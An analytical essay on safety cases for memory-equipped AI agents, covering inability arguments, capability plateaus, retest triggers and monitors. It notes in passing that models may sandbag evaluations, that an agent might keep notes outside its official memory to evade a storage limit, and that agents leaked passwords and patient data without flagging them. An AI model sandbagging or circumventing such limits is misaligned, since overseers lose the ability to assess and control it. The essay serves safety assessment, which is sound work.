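*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) sorts arguments that an AI system is safe into four categories. These are inability (the system cannot cause a catastrophe in any realistic setting), control (it cannot do so under the developer's restrictions), trustworthiness (it could but will not), and deference (credible AI advisers judge it safe). *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) predicts that early safety cases will rely on inability but later ones will not, because systems that keep improving will eventually cross dangerous capability thresholds.

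The inability argument in Clymer and colleagues' framework has six premises:

1. A red team, whose job is to find ways to cause harm, has identified the strategies that users or the AI system could pursue.
2. A system that fails certain safe "proxy tasks" cannot carry out those strategies.
3. The system fails the proxy tasks even after developers fine-tune it to do them.
4. Fine-tuning reliably brings out the relevant capabilities.
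5. The system will keep failing "even as they learn or are modified during the deployment window".
6. The red team is about as good at finding strategies as the users and the system itself.

The deployment window is the period the safety case covers, and extending it requires a new assessment. For an agent with persistent memory, the fifth premise is the hardest to defend. Clymer and colleagues suggest monitoring capabilities after deployment, or forecasting them and showing a comfortable margin. Their example forecast extrapolates from training compute, while a plateau argument extrapolates from accumulated experience.

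Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, work out an inability argument for cyberattacks. They start with a specific danger, such as an AI system that helps a technical non-expert find weaknesses in critical infrastructure with the skill of a cybersecurity apprentice. They then choose proxy tasks, in this case exercises in breaking into a system to find a hidden string, and set the pass mark based on how well people at each skill level do. They list "defeaters" for each claim, the reasons it might be false. The template also calls for a protocol for revising the case when circumstances change and another for taking the system offline.

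### From level scores to a claim about danger

Suppose the danger threshold for the running agent is a score of 60%. To get from "the scores have levelled off" to "the agent will stay below the threshold", its developer needs five premises:

1. Any agent that could do the dangerous thing would score at least 60% on the probes.
2. The scores show what the agent can do at full effort.
3. Growth has really slowed to a stated rate.
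4. Whatever slowed it will continue to do so for the whole deployment window.
5. The deployed agent will have the same model, tools, memory and kind of work as the tested one.

If each of the five premises has a 95% chance of being true and they are independent, the chance that all five are true is only 77%. To be 95% sure of all five, the developer needs about 99% confidence in each. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) found the same problem in a fragment of Goemans and colleagues' template. They needed 99.3% confidence in each of the fragment's seven components to reach 95% overall, and they doubted that anyone could be that confident in claims about the future.

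The premise about the probes fails if the danger does not require the ability they measure. Google DeepMind argued that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by covertly pursuing its own aims, partly because such harm would require the stealth of a top human. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* cites Knight Capital as a counterexample. In 2012, the trading firm deployed faulty code that sent more than four million orders in 45 minutes and lost it over $460 million, without any stealth. A plateau in stealth scores would not rule out a similar accident.

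Testing at full effort means improving the prompts, tools and fine-tuning until further work brings little gain. For an agent with persistent memory, it should also mean improving the memory. Evaluators could give a copy of the agent the best notes they can assemble, from other runs or from human experts, and test it on the danger probes. If the copy still scores well below 60%, this is better evidence than a curve, because the test includes lessons the agent has not yet learned. Scores might also understate a model's ability because it deliberately underperforms in tests.

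The running agent's record only weakly supports the claim that growth has slowed, because the equivalence test on its last ten checkpoints could not rule out growth fast enough to reach 60% within another 2,000 tasks. A tight limit on steps or tokens per probe can also flatten the scores by itself.

Whether growth will stay slow depends on what slowed it. If the agent has learned all it can from its work, the plateau lasts until the work changes. If storage is the limit, the plateau lasts only while the operator keeps that limit in place, so the safety argument rests on control rather than inability. The developer must then show that neither the users nor the agent can get around the limit. An agent with access to a file system, for example, might keep notes outside its official memory. If nobody knows why growth slowed, the developer has no good reason to expect the plateau to last.

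A safety claim can easily leave unclear how closely the tested system matches the deployed one. The reviewers of DeepMind's case could not tell whether the "AI model" it covered meant only the language model or also included its harness, long-term memory and tools. If a developer publishes a model's weights, users can add any of these, and the developer can't withdraw the copies they have downloaded.

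### When the agent crosses 60%

The four illustrative curves for the agent in our running example show what a ceiling adds to the safety argument. Curve L, for example, crosses 60 when 30 + 6 ln t = 60, so ln t = 5 and t ≈ 148, or 14,800 tasks. The table lists the crossing points and the scores at 5,000 tasks.

| Curve | Ceiling | Score at 5,000 tasks | Tasks needed to reach 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
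| E | 48.5% | 48.5% | never |
| H | 69.9% | 51.7% | 106,000 |
| L | none | 53.5% | 14,800 |
| P | none | 56.0% | 7,500 |

Suppose the developer claims only that the agent will stay below 60% until it has completed 5,000 tasks. That is true on all four curves, including the two without a ceiling. The same claim for 200,000 tasks would be false on H, even though H has a ceiling. A time-limited safety claim therefore depends on how high the agent could score by the end of the period, and a ceiling is neither necessary nor sufficient to support it.

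### What the crossing points leave out

These crossing points treat each curve as exact, and the four curves do not cover every possibility. The square-root curve

S = 26.8 + 4.9√t

stays within two points of P over the first 20 checkpoints. If the scores fell exactly on P, choosing S instead would add only about 0.6 to −2 ln L, far too little to reject it. But S reaches 60% after about 4,600 tasks, so the claim about 5,000 tasks would be false.

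A cautious assessor would also allow for sampling error and for tests that did not bring out the agent's full ability. The table starts from S, the highest of the five curves, and adds an assumed 5 points for ability the tests missed. It then adds the one-sided 95% margin for a square-root curve fitted to 20 scores with independent errors of 3.5 points.

| Total tasks covered by the claim | 2,500 | 3,000 | 5,000 |
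|---|---|---|---|
| Score on S | 51.3% | 53.7% | 61.5% |
| With 5 points for fuller effort | 56.3% | 58.7% | 66.5% |
| With sampling error as well | 59.1% | 62.0% | 71.8% |

With these allowances, the record supports a claim up to 2,500 tasks, only 500 more than the agent has completed. This assumes growth is slowing at least as much as on S. A straight line also fits P's first 20 values, just within the usual cut-off, and with the same allowances it gives about 62% at 2,500 tasks. An assessor who could not rule out the straight line would have to limit the claim to about 2,200 tasks.

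These figures apply only to the agent the evaluators tested. If independent copies differ by about 2.7 points, as the web-browsing experiments with memory suggested, the margin for an untested copy is wider, and the figure for 2,500 tasks on S rises to about 62%.

### The best case for relying on a plateau

A developer can make a much stronger argument by explaining the plateau and testing the agent for as long as it will be used. Suppose a copy's capability starts growing again when it gets more storage, which suggests that limited storage caused the plateau. The developer then enforces the storage limit outside the agent's control and runs ten independent copies through 5,000 tasks each. All ten level off, with a mean final score of 50% and a standard deviation of 3 percentage points. The developer asks for permission to run one more copy, with the same model, tools and kind of work, for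 no more than 5,000 tasks.

This argument does not require extrapolating to more experience, so it does not depend on the choice of curve. If the copies' scores follow a normal distribution, the chance that the next copy ends above 60% is about 0.6%, allowing for the small number of runs. The true chance is probably lower, because the standard deviation includes test noise. It may still be too high for a large deployment. At about 0.6%, the developer should expect five or six of every 1,000 copies to end above the threshold.

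A safety margin is more convincing if the developer measures it in more than one way. Clymer and colleagues recommend testing easier versions of the dangerous task and its components. An agent that fails even the easy versions is further from danger than one that fails only at the last step, though both may score the same on the full task. Clymer and colleagues rate arguments that a system is unable to cause harm as potentially strong for weak systems. They expect these arguments to fail for systems that can automate much of human work, because such systems would probably have some of the dangerous capabilities.

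### What can end a plateau

The strongest argument against relying on a plateau is that operators have ordinary commercial reasons to change the conditions that produced it. For example, they may buy more storage to make the agent more useful, and if a lack of storage had stopped the agent's growth, that growth would resume.

They may also replace the model while keeping the memory. The new model starts with notes from thousands of tasks and may make better use of them. If an upgrade raised every score by 5 points, the agent would cross 60% after 4,500 tasks instead of 7,500 on P, 6,500 instead of 14,800 on L, and 13,800 instead of 106,000 on H. An agent that had already completed 7,000 tasks on L would cross the threshold as soon as it was upgraded.

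New tools can have the same effect, and agents sometimes make their own. *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement* (2026) cites experiments by Shao and colleagues in which agents that changed through experience created and reused unsafe tools. An agent may therefore have tools that evaluators never tested, even if the operator added none.

Sharing memory makes experience accumulate faster. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) describes fleets of agents that work from a common store. A single agent that completes 50 tasks a day would need 296 days to reach L's crossing point of 14,800 tasks. Twenty such agents that share all their notes would reach it in about 15 days, assuming every agent's lessons are equally useful to the others. Duplicate or conflicting notes would slow growth, but a safety claim based only on each agent's own task count could still expire far too late.

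The developer's argument can still hold for a fixed configuration, but it no longer applies once the configuration changes, even if the safety case has not expired.

### Safety failures that grow with memory

An agent can also become less safe without becoming more capable. *Remembering More, Risking More* (Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues, 2026) studies office assistants that store notes from routine work, with no attacker involved. In one example, an assistant at a medical practice answers a diabetic patient's question by copying details from another patient's records.

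They first ran an email agent on 1,867 messages from an Enron employee's mailbox, written as the company approached collapse. Violations accumulated both with and without memory because the emails became more sensitive. To separate the effect of memory from that of the emails, they saved the memory after every 200 interactions and tested each saved copy on the same 40 probes without letting the tests change it. They counted a violation only if the response was unsafe with memory and safe without it, and the unsafe content could have come from the memory.

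In tests of eight memory designs on two simulated workplaces and the Enron emails, violation rates usually rose as memory accumulated. In the simulated workplaces, they reached about 30% to 50% for designs that kept notes for a long time and searched them broadly, but stayed at about 10% to 20% for short-term memory. Shuffling the interactions weakened the rise for some designs but did not remove it, so the amount of stored material mattered more than its order. These rates overstate the risk in ordinary use because the stress tests used inputs that had already caused a violation in a pilot. Rates on randomly chosen inputs were lower but also rose as memory accumulated.

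A second experiment used agents that work directly with a developer's files. The researchers planted recognisable passwords, gave the agents 20 routine tasks, and varied the amount of unrelated material in memory from none to 20,000 tokens. The share of tasks in which an agent exposed a password rose with the amount of unrelated material in all seven combinations of model and platform. With GPT-5.4, it reached 10% (two of 20 tasks) on one platform and 30% (six of 20) on the other. No agent flagged the problem. The seven results are not independent, since every agent had the same tasks and the same unrelated material.

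The experiments did not track skill, so they do not show that violations rose while skill stayed flat. But these violations required no new skill. An assistant that can quote a patient's record to the right person already has the skill to quote it to the wrong one, and the filler in the second experiment was unrelated to the tasks. Flat capability scores are therefore no reason to expect a flat violation rate. Evaluators need to measure both on the same checkpoints and plot a separate curve for each.

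Other work also points to risks from ordinary use. *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement* reports experiments in which failures arose without poisoned memory or hostile instructions, even though the prompts told the agents to respect the limits of their authorisation. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reviews 683 papers and concludes that harmless information can become unsafe when an agent reuses it more widely than its original purpose allowed. For example, a note about how one user approved a payment could become a general rule for approving payments.

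A monitor can catch some of these failures before the agent responds. Al-Tawaha and colleagues built one that examines the retrieved notes, and it detected 97% of violations in the medical setting and 98% in a university registrar's office. Judging from its other reported scores, roughly half of its warnings in the medical setting and three in five in the registrar's office were false alarms. A monitor like this supports a control argument but does not strengthen the inability argument.

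### What current rules require

Existing frameworks mostly schedule reassessment by the calendar or by product release. The model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro sets alert thresholds below the dangerous capability levels. If a model stays under an alert threshold, DeepMind assumes that models developed before the next regular test will stay below the dangerous level. This is a time-limited claim like the one the agent's developer wants to make, except that it covers successive models. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* objects that developers are actively trying to improve some of these capabilities because they make products more useful.

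Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version effective from 8 July, provides for Risk Reports and external review. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, which analyzes an earlier version, explains that the reports give the company's reasons for continuing to develop and deploy its models. An independent third party must review a report if the company has redacted it significantly and the model is "highly capable", which GovAI calls a very high bar. For an agent with persistent memory, such a report is useful only if it specifies how much memory and which tools it covers.

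In the European Union, the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) is a voluntary way for developers to meet some of their obligations under the AI Act. The European Commission can enforce those obligations from 2 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Developers who sign the Code must give regulators a safety and security report before putting a model on the market, according to *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a summary by the law firm BCLP. They must also repeat the risk assessment at least every 12 months, and sooner if they are concerned that their framework may be inadequate.

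A yearly assessment alone would come too late for the running agent. At 50 tasks a day, it completes about 18,000 tasks in a year, and it would cross 60% on both L and P before the year ended. The developer would have to treat memory growth as a reason to assess the agent sooner. Responsibility may also be split, because the company that runs an agent and keeps its memory often did not develop the model.

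*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) examines this situation through a fictional robotics company that uses another developer's model to write code. It finds that such a company would benefit from a safety case for the model itself, but that developers do not currently supply these to customers. It also considers whether the agent's capabilities could grow while the company's own safety claim is still in force.

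*Mind The Gap* (2026) criticises government guidance in New South Wales for saying that agents "adapt continuously through learning". It argues that most deployed agents only retrieve stored text while the model's weights stay fixed. This description is fair, but a rule that required retesting only when the weights changed would miss any capability growth that comes from stored text.

### Conditions for a time-limited claim

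A safety claim should expire after a set number of days or tasks, whichever comes first. If several agents share a memory, the count should include all their tasks. For the running agent, the limit would be 2,500 tasks, or 2,200 if the assessor considers straight-line growth plausible. Each renewal adds checkpoints to the record, so later periods could be longer if growth continues to slow.

Between renewals, the operator needs a score that triggers a pause. Suppose the agent is tested every 500 tasks and the operator allows for growth of 0.8 points per hundred tasks, about the slope of the straight line. The agent could then gain 4 points before the next test, so the operator has to detect when its true score reaches 56%. With 200 probes and a standard error of 3.5 points, a trigger at about 50% would detect this 95% of the time. But an agent whose true score had levelled off at 48% would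 set off the trigger in about a quarter of tests. With 800 probes and independent errors, the trigger could be 53%, and false alarms would be rare.

Some changes should end the claim immediately, whatever the date:

| Change | Retest before the agent resumes work |
|---|---|
| New model or model version | The new model, with the existing memory and with none |
| More storage, or more reading per query | The current memory under the new limits |
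| New tool or permission, including a tool the agent wrote | The danger probes, with the tool available |
| Imported or shared notes | The combined memory |
| New kind of work | The existing probes and new ones for that work |
| Score above the trigger | The same checkpoint, with more probes |

These conditions work only if someone stops the agent. Goemans and colleagues list the incentive to keep a profitable system running as one of their defeaters. Barrett and colleagues asked 50 instances of a language model, each playing a different expert, how likely this problem was, and got an average of 67%. The estimate varied little when they repeated the exercise, which shows the method is consistent but not that it is accurate. An operator can reduce the problem by making expiry automatic, so that the harness does not load the memory until an assessor renews the claim.

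A memory limit has to cover everywhere the agent can leave information for itself, including its working files, its tools and any store it shares with other agents. Limiting what the agent can retrieve may reduce safety failures as well as capability, since agents with short-term memory had the lowest violation rates in the office experiments.

Resetting the agent's memory can remove the need to extrapolate beyond the amount of experience tested. If the operator clears the memory every 2,000 tasks, the agent never has more experience than the evaluators have tested, but it loses its 18-point gain each time. Restoring the checkpoint from 1,500 tasks instead would keep most of the gain, because L is at 46.2% there, compared with 48.0% at 2,000. The agent may still learn different lessons after each restoration, so the operator should keep testing it.

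A reset must also be complete, which is hard to verify. Ding and colleagues point out that a deleted record can survive in a summary the agent made from it, and *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* found few studies of secure deletion or rollback. An evaluator can test the agent right after a reset and use an equivalence test to check that its score has returned to about 30%. Chen and colleagues recommend testing again after the agent has resumed learning, because a harmful influence that seemed to be gone may reappear.
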